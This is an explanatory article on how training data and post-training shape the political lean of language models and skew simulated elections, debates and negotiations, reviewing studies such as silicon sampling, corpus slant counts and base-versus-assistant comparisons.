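# Political neutrality in language-model simulations: how training data skews simulated elections, debates and negotiations

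## What a political simulation is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

In a political simulation with a large language model, the model plays political roles, such as voters answering a pollster, opponents in an argument or parties bargaining over a coalition. The people running the simulation treat its output as evidence of how real people would vote, argue or settle. Political scientists began using the method in the early 2020s, partly because it is so cheap, and campaigns are now considering it too. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters, which a party could use to test a message before real voters hear it.

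The models used in these simulations learned from text in which some political views and cultures appear far more often than others. Developers then trained most of them further to be helpful and inoffensive assistants. Either stage can make simulated results differ from what real people would do. People usually ask for the models to be neutral, but neutrality can mean different things, and some versions of it make simulations worse.

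### How a text predictor comes to play a voter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a novel or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation, adjusts the model's internal numbers, and repeats this over trillions of word fragments. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because continuing a forum quarrel well requires it to capture what each participant wants and how each one writes. A base model can therefore write as a great many characters but has no single voice of its own.

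Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea as a formula. The probability of an utterance u after a context c is a weighted average over possible speakers z:

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c)

The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and the speaker makes some utterances more likely than others. The resulting mixture matches the human one only if the training text represents the people being simulated, which is an explicit condition of the derivation. This condition matters for politics because researchers who have measured the text's political content find it lopsided.

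Post-training turns a base model into the kind of assistant most people know. Developers train the model on example dialogues, then have people score alternative responses and train it toward the ones they preferred. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, also describe refusal training, in which the example response to an offensive request is a refusal. Marks and colleagues see this process as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many. Kang and colleagues argue that, in terms of the formula, the speaker's personality then hardly depends on the context.

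To simulate a voter with either kind of model, a researcher writes a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as. In the simplest prompt in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the persona consists of age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, income, place of residence and a few similar facts. The year and a question follow the persona, and the model answers whether this resident will vote Democratic, will vote Republican or has no preference. A base model continues instructions instead of following them, so the researcher writes the persona in the first person and stops mid-sentence, at a point where the most likely continuation is a candidate's name. The answers from many personas together form a silicon sample.

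Simulated electorates are the simplest case, since each persona votes alone and the researcher adds up the votes. Yu and colleagues had more than 330,000 synthetic personas available, and they chose elections partly because official results provide a clear ground truth. In a simulated debate, two or more personas take turns responding to each other, and the researcher tracks how their positions change. In a simulated negotiation, the personas also have interests and something to divide, such as ministries, budget lines or territory, and the talks end in a deal or a breakdown. Debates are harder to check against reality than elections, and negotiations are harder still. Every election produces a count, but someone has to organise and record a debate among real people before there is anything to compare, and negotiations between states mostly happen once, with much of the record closed.

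### The first silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling". They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 and which had gone through little post-training. They thought a model contains many biases, each tied to some group of people, whereas most discussions at the time treated bias as a single fault to be reduced. A researcher who can call up the right bias, they thought, has a useful tool. This requires a property they named algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the links among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real subgroups.

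"Out of One, Many" proposed four criteria for judging how faithfully a language model simulates people. First, people should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Second, a reader should be able to infer the persona from the answer. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the persona in form and tone. Fourth, the relationships between background, attitudes and behaviour in the model's answers should resemble those in human data.

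"Out of One, Many" gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each respondent in several real surveys. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican", then gives the speaker's race, sex, wealth and age, and stops where the speaker is about to list four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 completed it with "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists written by humans or GPT-3. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly about seven percentage points more often from the human lists, so GPT-3's lists had lost some of the political information.

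The vote study is the one that later work builds on. The backstories came from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and ended with the words "In [year], I voted for". The results, in percent:

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the two-party vote, GPT-3 | 39.1 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Republican share of the two-party vote, survey respondents | 40.4 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
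| Persona and respondent vote alike, whole sample | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| The same, strong partisans | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The same, weak partisans | 74 | 74 | 82 |
| The same, pure independents | 59 | 62 | 53 |

The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because those backstories contained the words "strong Republican" or "strong Democrat", and a person told only that would probably have done about as well. For pure independents, whose backstories reveal the least about their vote, GPT-3's accuracy was close to chance, although Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. Their last study, in which GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and produced the twelfth, gives better evidence of fidelity. The associations between answers in the silicon sample differed from those in the human sample by an average of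 0.026, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

GPT-3 was less accurate on the totals. It came out 1.3 points too Democratic in 2012, 4.5 points too Democratic in 2016 and 6 points too Republican in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after its training text ended. Argyle and colleagues call this a mild amount of bias. That is fair for studying which groups lean which way, but a six-point error is too large for calling a close election.

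Their method was meant to deal with one source of such errors. It computes the vote V by averaging over backstories B:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

By default, a model supplies both factors, and its mix of people, P(B), resembles the people who write on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with backstories from a nationally representative survey. But P(V | B), the way a person with a given backstory votes, still comes from the model. If the training text caricatures rural Catholics, even a representative set of rural Catholic personas will reproduce the caricature.

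### Three meanings of neutral

A model can be neutral in the sense of having no stance. When asked about abortion or a candidate without being given a role to play, it takes no side or declines to answer. In tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes.

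Neutral can also mean even-handed, so that swapping the names of the parties doesn't change the tone or substance of the answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, makes a version of this measurable. People on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer fairly includes their view. Among the answers that all sides approve of at the same rate, the one with the highest rate is chosen.

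For a simulation, neutrality can also mean that the simulated population matches the real one, both overall and within each group. This is close to what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity. A simulation that is neutral in this sense need not be balanced, because real electorates are not balanced.

A small example shows how the meanings differ. In an electorate of 100 strong partisans, 50 support party A and 50 support party B. On election day, two of A's supporters vote for B and four of B's vote for A, so A wins by 52 to 48.

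Suppose an assistant plays these voters and has every persona answer that both parties have good points. If forced to choose, each persona is equally likely to pick either party, so the expected result is 50 to 50. The assistant is even-handed and takes no stance, and its total is only two points off, but it has half of A's strongest supporters voting for B.

Now suppose a model plays partisans convincingly but treats the parties as symmetric, with three defectors on each side. Its total is also 50 to 50, so the total alone doesn't distinguish it from the balanced assistant, even though it represents the electorate far better. It still fails to predict the winner because the real parties were not symmetric.

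The only one of these models worth running is the faithful one, which would produce two defectors from A and four from B, and get 52 to 48. It treats the parties unevenly, since B's supporters defect twice as often, and with no persona in the prompt it might even favour A. By the tests that people usually apply to chatbots, it is biased.

The balanced assistant exaggerates something real models do. Lyman and colleagues took six open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and gave them personas with an attitude toward some group ("I dislike...") and an unfinished sentence in which to express it. The base versions commented as an AI assistant in under 1 percent of completions. The post-trained versions did so in about two-thirds, and in almost a quarter even when explicitly told not to. When persona and target were both partisan, however, the two versions voiced opinions, and kept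 to the persona's attitude, at nearly the same rates.

In Lyman and colleagues' second experiment, which repeated the four-word lists, even-handedness conflicted with fidelity. Human respondents used negative and extreme words more often about Republicans than about Democrats, and so did the base models. Post-training greatly reduced that gap, so the models treated the parties more evenly but simulated the public less accurately. The post-trained models also followed the format better and mentioned social groups about as often as people did, whereas the base models mentioned them more often. The researchers conclude that neither kind of model is always the better simulator.

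Kang and colleagues argue that good assistants make poor stand-ins for people. They compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on everyday conversation. The post-trained versions assigned much lower probability to real human replies than to their own output, while the base versions assigned nearly equal probability to both. The study did not cover politics, and its largest model had 24 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result holds for the biggest assistants of 2026.

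Which meaning of neutrality should apply depends on how the model is used. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, ask researchers to state their target of inference, the real-world thing they want to draw a conclusion about, before judging whether a model has succeeded or failed. If the target is an electorate, fidelity must come first. A chatbot that explains a ballot measure to citizens has no population to imitate, so the other two meanings are the sensible ones.

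### The impossibility argument, and what a real population changes

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue on philosophical and technical grounds that no AI system can be fully neutral. They say the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a political position too, and that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality also favours some outlooks over others, because it rests on values such as tolerance and civility. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. On the technical side, people with views of their own select the training data and score the responses. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give individual answers that are slanted.

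They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they offer developers eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a question, sidestep it, present all the reasonable views, or answer with a label that discloses the slant. A whole system can respond the same way to every user, mirror each user's leanings, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth way is a market where users can choose among many systems with different slants.

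This argument is persuasive for assistants that inform citizens, but a simulated electorate is different because it can be compared with a real one. If the real vote was 52 to 48, a simulator that reports 57 to 43 is wrong, whether or not the political spectrum has a centre. Its accuracy can also be tested, at least when the vote takes place after the model's training, as the American midterms of November 2026 did for many models. The technical half of the argument applies better to simulations than the rest does. The training text is still lopsided and the raters still have opinions, although averaging over thousands of personas removes most of the randomness.

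Researchers must also judge which population a simulation should match. In 2020 Donald Trump won 41.2 percent of the two-party vote among the survey respondents GPT-3 was imitating, and about 47.7 percent in the official count. GPT-3 gave him 47.2 percent, which is about half a point below the official count but six points above the survey. The survey is the right comparison because the backstories described its respondents, but a careless researcher could have used the official count and reported that the simulation was very accurate.

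Several of the eight approximations become defects when the model plays a voter. If the model refuses to answer, the simulation loses a respondent, and if it sets out all the reasonable views, it answers as a balanced assistant instead of as the voter. Fisher and colleagues write the rule of responding alike to everyone as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of background information. If K and L are personas, the rule requires a strong Democrat and a strong Republican to give nearly the same answer. Mirroring the user comes closest to what a simulator needs, provided the model mirrors the persona instead. For prompts that force a viewpoint, such as "Respond as a U.S. Republican", Fisher and colleagues favour an answer in role with its slant labelled. In a silicon sample, that label belongs on the published result, because labelling each ballot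 would add an assistant's commentary to the voter's answer.

Debates and negotiations often have no record of real people to compare the simulation with. In those cases, the argument that neutrality is impossible applies almost in full, and the researcher has to choose a standard of balance, state it and defend it.

### The path of a skew

A skew is a systematic difference in one direction between the simulated result and the real one. It can begin in the training text, before anyone writes a persona, because some views appear more often or are presented more sympathetically than others. Training turns that imbalance into a default stance, the position the model takes when it has no role to play, and post-training can strengthen, hide or move that stance. The stance then affects the persona answers, probably most where the persona offers little guidance, as with GPT-3's independents. In a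 debate or a negotiation, the personas also respond to one another, so a slight lean in each can build up over the rounds. Adding up thousands of answers cancels the errors that point in different directions but keeps the one they share, so a very large silicon sample can be precise but wrong. Finally, a researcher, a campaign or a journalist may take the resulting number for a fact about people.

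## How political content in training text becomes a model's default stance

Tracing a model's political lean to its training text requires access to that text, and most developers keep theirs private. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the few models whose makers publish the data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough count so far in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, the current version of which covers the OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families. They chose these three because their pretraining corpora don't overlap, so a skew common to all of them can't come from shared pretraining datasets.

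### Counting the political documents

Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, runs to about four terabytes, too much to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded the code and mathematics portions, then removed documents that were not in English. Two open language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each remaining document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral covers both apolitical documents, such as recipes, and political ones with no evident slant. When only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. When the models disagreed about the direction of the slant, they used Gemma's.

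| Dataset | Stage and model | Documents | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
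| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Slanted documents make up about 5.4 percent of the pretraining text on average and about 2.5 percent of the post-training text. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios from 1.66:1 to 6.28:1, and the imbalance is largest in the two post-training datasets.

Those two ratios may partly reflect the kind of answer developers want from an assistant. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the slanted documents by topic, several of the common groups in the post-training data had keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respectful", which sound like an assistant's reply to an offensive request. The classifier's instructions listed support for social justice as a sign of the left, so the classifier would probably label many such replies left-leaning, even if the people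 who wrote or selected them never thought of them as political.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also cover different topics. Left-leaning documents focus on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focus on markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Both discuss the federal government, climate and China. The training data therefore contains less conservative writing on housing than the overall ratio suggests, which could matter when a model plays a conservative tenant.

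The reliability of the ratios depends on the classifier's mistakes. In a test on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, usually because it labeled the others neutral. Ceron and colleagues reasonably infer that they may be underestimating the amount of left-leaning text. But the classifier also labeled about 14 percent of the neutral news articles as slanted. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged some 13 percent of a typical web corpus, and it flagged only about 5 percent in total, so it must do much better on ordinary web pages than on news. How much better is unknown, because the second test set contains web documents but no neutral ones. If even one apolitical page in fifty is labeled slanted, roughly a third of the slanted documents in the pretraining samples are mistakes. The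 measured ratios are then too high if the mistakes lean left more heavily than the genuinely slanted documents, and too low if they lean left less heavily.

A check that didn't use a language model to judge slant also showed a lean to the left. Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses in three of the corpora against 94 popular American news outlets, and between 80 and 86 percent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning, so the result reflects which American news sites are popular as much as how the corpora were filtered. The direction of the imbalance seems to merit at least medium confidence, but the exact ratios do not.

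### From documents to positions

A left-leaning document might be about abortion or about rent, so Ceron and colleagues also measured where each corpus stands on eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, recorded whether a document supported or opposed each policy. With S documents in support and O opposed, the corpus scores

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to +1. For RefinedWeb, the published counts work out as follows:

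| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
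| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

To put the models on the same scale, the researchers took 239 statements from voting advice applications, the online quizzes that match voters to parties, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negated one and an inverted one, which help to expose a model that agrees with everything. Twelve different instructions made that 72 prompts, and 30 runs of each made 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model m on policy p is then an average over the set J of statements that bear on the policy:

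Stance(p, m) = (1/|J|) · Σ a(p, j) · r(m, j)

Here r is the model's response to statement j, from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement, and a indicates whether agreeing means supporting or opposing the policy. A score near zero means the model's responses don't consistently support or oppose the policy.

The models mostly favoured the first four policies in the table and opposed the others, with little preference on law and order. Across the eight issues, the stances of the base version of OLMo 3 correlated at 0.92 and 0.91 with its two pretraining datasets. After training on example answers, the model correlated at 0.96 with those examples, and after preference training it correlated at 0.93 with the preference data. The correlation for Falcon 2 was 0.88. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its correlation of 0.66 is not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93).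 The mean across all pairs of model and dataset is 0.88.

### What the correlations can support

These very high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only eight points. Five of the seven pairs behind the mean also involve OLMo 3, and two of those five use the same preference data, so the seven pairs amount to something closer to three findings than to seven.

The choice of issues causes a bigger problem. Four of the eight are policies that the left tends to favour, and four are policies that the right does. Any left-leaning corpus or model will score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. Even a crude model that scored +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores above, slightly higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. So the correlations show that the data and the models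 lean the same way, but they are much weaker evidence that a model absorbs how strongly its own corpus leans on each issue.

Ceron and colleagues found that law and order has a weak score in nearly all the data and in most of the models. This fits the idea that a clear signal in the text produces a clear stance, but it is only one issue, and in RefinedWeb the migration score is even closer to zero.

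The corpora are also too similar for a proper comparison. Their stance scores correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model would match another model's training data about as well as its own. The study had no access to an openly published corpus that leans right and a model pretrained on it.

The language models that labelled the documents were trained on much the same internet text as the models under study. If the two groups of models share a bias, such as treating a progressive premise as plain fact, it will affect both sides of the comparison. Ceron and colleagues checked the stance labels against 200 documents annotated by two people, and the labels matched reasonably well. The two annotators agreed closely with each other about environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but only moderately about financial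 policy (0.48).

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish cause. A base model's political positions almost certainly come from its training text, since it has no other source for them, but it is unclear which property of the text matters. It could be the number of documents on each side, their tone, how often the training run repeats them, or how closely a political view appears to reliable factual writing. A developer who wanted to shift a model's stance would need to know which property to change, and a correlation over eight issues isn't enough to identify it.

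### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used more questions and compared the models' answers with human ones. The human answers came from an American survey on 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One question asked whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had decided they could not, and 77.4 percent of Republicans agreed with the decision, compared with 29 percent of Democrats. Eight models answered each question 30 times. To compare the models with training data as well, Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Llama 3 70B rate on a five-point scale how far each document supported the Court's decision.

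Only the two OLMo models in the study had trained on exactly the corpus that the researchers searched, an earlier version of Dolma. Their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues reported, but they come from 32 questions and are harder to attribute to a general left lean shared by the models and the corpus. The OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. If they shared only a left lean with the corpus, they should have matched Democratic respondents about as well as they matched Dolma.

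That partly answers the objection about the choice of issues. It doesn't answer the objection about the instrument, because a language model, Llama 3, scored the corpora, while the survey respondents gave their own views. Some of the similarity between models and corpora could therefore be similarity between the models and Llama 3. The pattern across models also suggests a more general effect than each model reproducing its own data. Most of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, correlated with Dolma and two similar corpora whether or not they had trained on them. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with the nearest public equivalent of its corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference too small to be meaningful. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any of the English corpora tested, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its views come from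 text in other languages.

The most useful finding for someone planning a simulation is that only Llama 3 70B and an older model, T0, gave answers that correlated significantly with what Americans said. People who write web pages about a court case are not a representative sample of the people who have opinions about it.

Which topics lean politically matters as much as the overall balance of the training text. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus used to train Google's T5 and PaLM models. The researchers had a language model rate each document several times, each time as a reader with a different political outlook, and tested whether the average rating differed from neutral. Documents on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion leaned clearly to the left, while those on economic topics were fairly balanced.

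OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a consultancy's summary of the same research, lists the free market among the topics with a right-leaning and supportive slant. In RefinedWeb, Ceron and colleagues found nearly three documents against free-market policy for every one in favour. The two studies used different corpora, but their different methods probably explain more of the gap. The C4 study found its free-market documents through a search by topic, which would pick up plenty of business writing that praises competition without taking a party's side. Ceron and colleagues' first classifier excludes most such writing as neutral before its stance is scored. Whether web text is left-wing on economics therefore depends on whether an article praising competition counts as political. A language model trained on the text learns from such articles however they are classified.

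The same summary gives correlations between C4's slant and the answers of two small models, 0.56 for Llama 3.2 and 0.40 for Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 correlation is not statistically significant, and both are weak evidence because they are based on only 15 topics.

### Changing the text and measuring the model again

The direct way to test whether training text causes a model's political stance is to change the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this early, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, with models that are tiny by 2026 standards. They collected left, centre and right sets of text from news sites, and another three from the discussion site Reddit, all six of similar size. They then continued pretraining GPT-2, which writes text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, separately on each set. Before and after this training, they gave the models the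 Political Compass test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places a person on a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit text, which moved its social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on social questions and 0.90 on economic ones, and news text moved it by a little over 0.6 on both. Training longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

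Feng and colleagues split their training text into material from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre, but RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on the later right-wing Reddit text than on the earlier. The researchers guess that this reflects a new hostility on the American right to the economic establishment. If so, the model picked up more than a party label and followed a real shift of opinion within one camp, as a simulator of voters should.

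Fine-tuning can later shift an assistant's political stance with surprisingly little text. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 snippets from conservative magazines, books and synthetic answers, totalling about 6.8 million tokens. The model moved to the right on political tests, and a counterpart trained on left-wing material moved to the left. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, moved two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, towards chosen ideologies by training them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Other researchers have fine-tuned models in this way to argue one side in simulated debates. You et al. also ran a fine-tuning experiment and concluded that the slant of a web corpus can carry over into a model's answers.

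These experiments show that training on political text changes a model's political stance. They also make the corpus counts harder to interpret, because a few million word fragments late in training can outweigh the political balance of the trillions before them. None of the studies pretrained the same model twice from scratch on corpora that differed only in their politics, so they cannot show how much of an ordinary model's lean would disappear if its pretraining corpus held equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

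### Does the lean come from pretraining or from post-training?

Researchers can avoid a model's political lean by switching to a base model only if the lean comes from post-training rather than pretraining. For a while, the evidence seemed to point to post-training. Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, and on average they scored left of centre on nearly every test. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

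The base models also scored close to what random answers would have produced. A base model may follow a test question with another question, a change of subject or nonsense. In Rozado's study, 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11 percent for the conversational models. Even the responses that his software could match to an answer were doubtful, because on a sample of the base models' responses his own classification agreed with the software's in only 56 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for the conversational models.

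Noise of this kind pulls a score towards the middle. Suppose a model has a true lean of L, and a share n of its recorded answers are effectively random and average out to zero. The test will then report

observed lean = (1 − n) · L

The conversational models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis of the Political Compass. A base model with the same lean would score −1.1 if 70 percent of its answers were noise, which is easy to mistake for neutrality when only a few models are tested. Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive and allows that a lean from pretraining might become visible only after fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

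Rozado's next study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), gave that possibility some support. It added three methods that let the models write freely. He counted phrases typical of Democratic and Republican members of Congress, had a language model judge the slant of policy recommendations, and had it rate the sentiment of text about 290 public figures. On all three, base models leaned slightly left, while the orientation tests still placed them near the centre. Every base model leaned less than the least slanted conversational model. Rozado warns that incoherent writing may weaken these measurements too, and that phrases Democrats use, such as "gun violence" or "minimum wage", may simply be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget", in which case some of the lean in the phrase count isn't political.

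Ceron and colleagues dealt with the noise in base models' answers by collecting thousands of answers per statement, which let them detect weak preferences. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the later versions, but more weakly, and had no significant stance on two of the eight issues. Pythia, also a base model, had none on four. Older evidence conflicts with these results. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models started out further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning, as Fulay, Brannon and colleagues recount in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). The two studies used different models and questions, and a base model's answers depend heavily on wording. Tests that measure how probable a model makes each party's own texts don't require answers, and are probably better suited to this question.

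During post-training, many developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. Fulay and colleagues gave reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. An assistant trained with any of them would have had a small, steady incentive to sound left-wing.

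They then tried to take opinion out of the training by building new reward models that learned only to prefer true statements to false ones. They started from Pythia base models in three sizes and used four collections of facts, after removing the little political content these contained. In 11 of 12 cases the models still preferred the left-leaning statements. The preference was strongest on subjects such as labour unions and energy, and reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Differences in style between true and false statements could explain the result for one of the four collections, but not for the others.

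People usually cite this as evidence that post-training creates the lean, and for the ordinary reward models that may be right. The lean in the truth-trained ones seems to come from pretraining instead. Their fine-tuning data contained almost no politics, so the link between "true" and "left-leaning" most likely came from Pythia's pretraining on the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about two and a half to one. That would fit Rozado's suspicion that neutral fine-tuning can bring out a lean from pretraining. Alternatively, left-leaning statements on questions like climate change may more often agree with the scientific facts in the training set, or GPT-3.5, which wrote the paired statements, may have made one side sound more factual than the other.

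Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. She gave both the same 84 unfinished sentences and scored their internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The base model's scores spread over a range more than four times as wide as the post-trained model's. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained version answered political prompts with balanced summaries.

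We would expect this from a mixture of speakers. Such a base model has no single default stance, and the average of its answers depends on which speakers the test questions elicit. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship in place but disconnects it from what the model writes. She adds that cues about a user's party can reconnect it. A persona in a simulation supplies such cues.

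Tam also suggests that the left lean many studies report may be a product of their format. Most of them force the model to agree or disagree, so a model that would otherwise list arguments on both sides has to pick one. Her internal scores can't be used to settle this, because she derived the direction from the post-trained model, whose scores fall on the Republican side even when its text is balanced. Rozado's free-writing tests are evidence against the format as a general explanation, since conversational models leaned left there too, including a close relative of the one Tam studied. In simulated elections, the forced choice is realistic, because a ballot also requires one.

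*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the boldest claim on the other side. Rozado, as well as Agiza and colleagues, easily produced right-wing models through post-training, so post-training clearly doesn't always lead to a left lean. The claim could still hold for post-training towards the usual goals of harmlessness and honesty, and Fulay and colleagues' results lend it some support.

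Pretraining probably gives most models a slight lean to the left. Post-training then makes that lean more consistent when the model has to choose an answer, but hides much of it when the model can write freely. This account fits nearly all of these results, with the exception of Santurkar and colleagues'. It rests heavily on OLMo 3, the only model family in Ceron and colleagues' study with every training stage open to inspection. Even the OLMo 3 results don't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because its post-training examples lean further left than its pretraining text. A researcher who switches to a base model to avoid the lean can expect to reduce it but not eliminate it, and to get many unusable answers.

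### Other languages and state media

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. Ceron and colleagues discarded documents in other languages and defined left and right for their classifier by the positions of the Democratic and Republican parties, although the statements they put to the models came from European quizzes. A model trained on several languages has learned from political text in each, and the balance of left and right in that text may differ between languages.

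A model's political stance can change with the language of the prompt. Communications of the ACM reported that Rettenberger and colleagues tested models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, and got different political leanings from German and English prompts. Rettenberger thinks the German part of the training data may have different political content, or that models may simply work better in English. Larger models were less neutral than smaller ones and more consistent between the two languages. He doesn't know why, but noise may be part of the reason, because a small model that answers erratically will score nearer the centre, whatever its lean. However, Ceron and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found that steering a model's politics in one language also shifts its answers in others.

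Some of the text in these corpora comes from governments that control their press. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text. A research digest by Lantern describes a 2025 study of Chinese censorship and language models, which searched the archive for 326 Chinese government and state-media sites and found content from 325 of them. This shows that the material is available to almost any developer who uses the archive, but not how much of it there is or how much survives filtering. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media into an open training dataset and concluded, in the title of their *Nature* paper, that *State media control influences large language models*. Ceron and colleagues cite this paper, along with work by Graf and colleagues (2026), in arguing that large-scale manipulation of information is hard to prevent without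 knowing what is in the training data.

State control of the media can skew a corpus by adding official text and by keeping critical text from being published. The effect should be greatest in the language of the country concerned, where official outlets have fewer independent competitors. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents would miss this slant, because it favors a government rather than a side in American party politics. A simulated voter or official from such a country may then repeat what state media publish, and researchers may have no free election or open survey to check the simulation against.

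## Measuring a model's lean and a simulation's skew

A model's lean and a simulation's skew are different quantities, but people often report one as if it were the other. The lean is the model's default stance, which a researcher can measure without any voters, real or simulated. The skew depends on the model, the personas, the prompt and the election, and measuring it requires a real result for comparison.

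### Questionnaires and the forced choice

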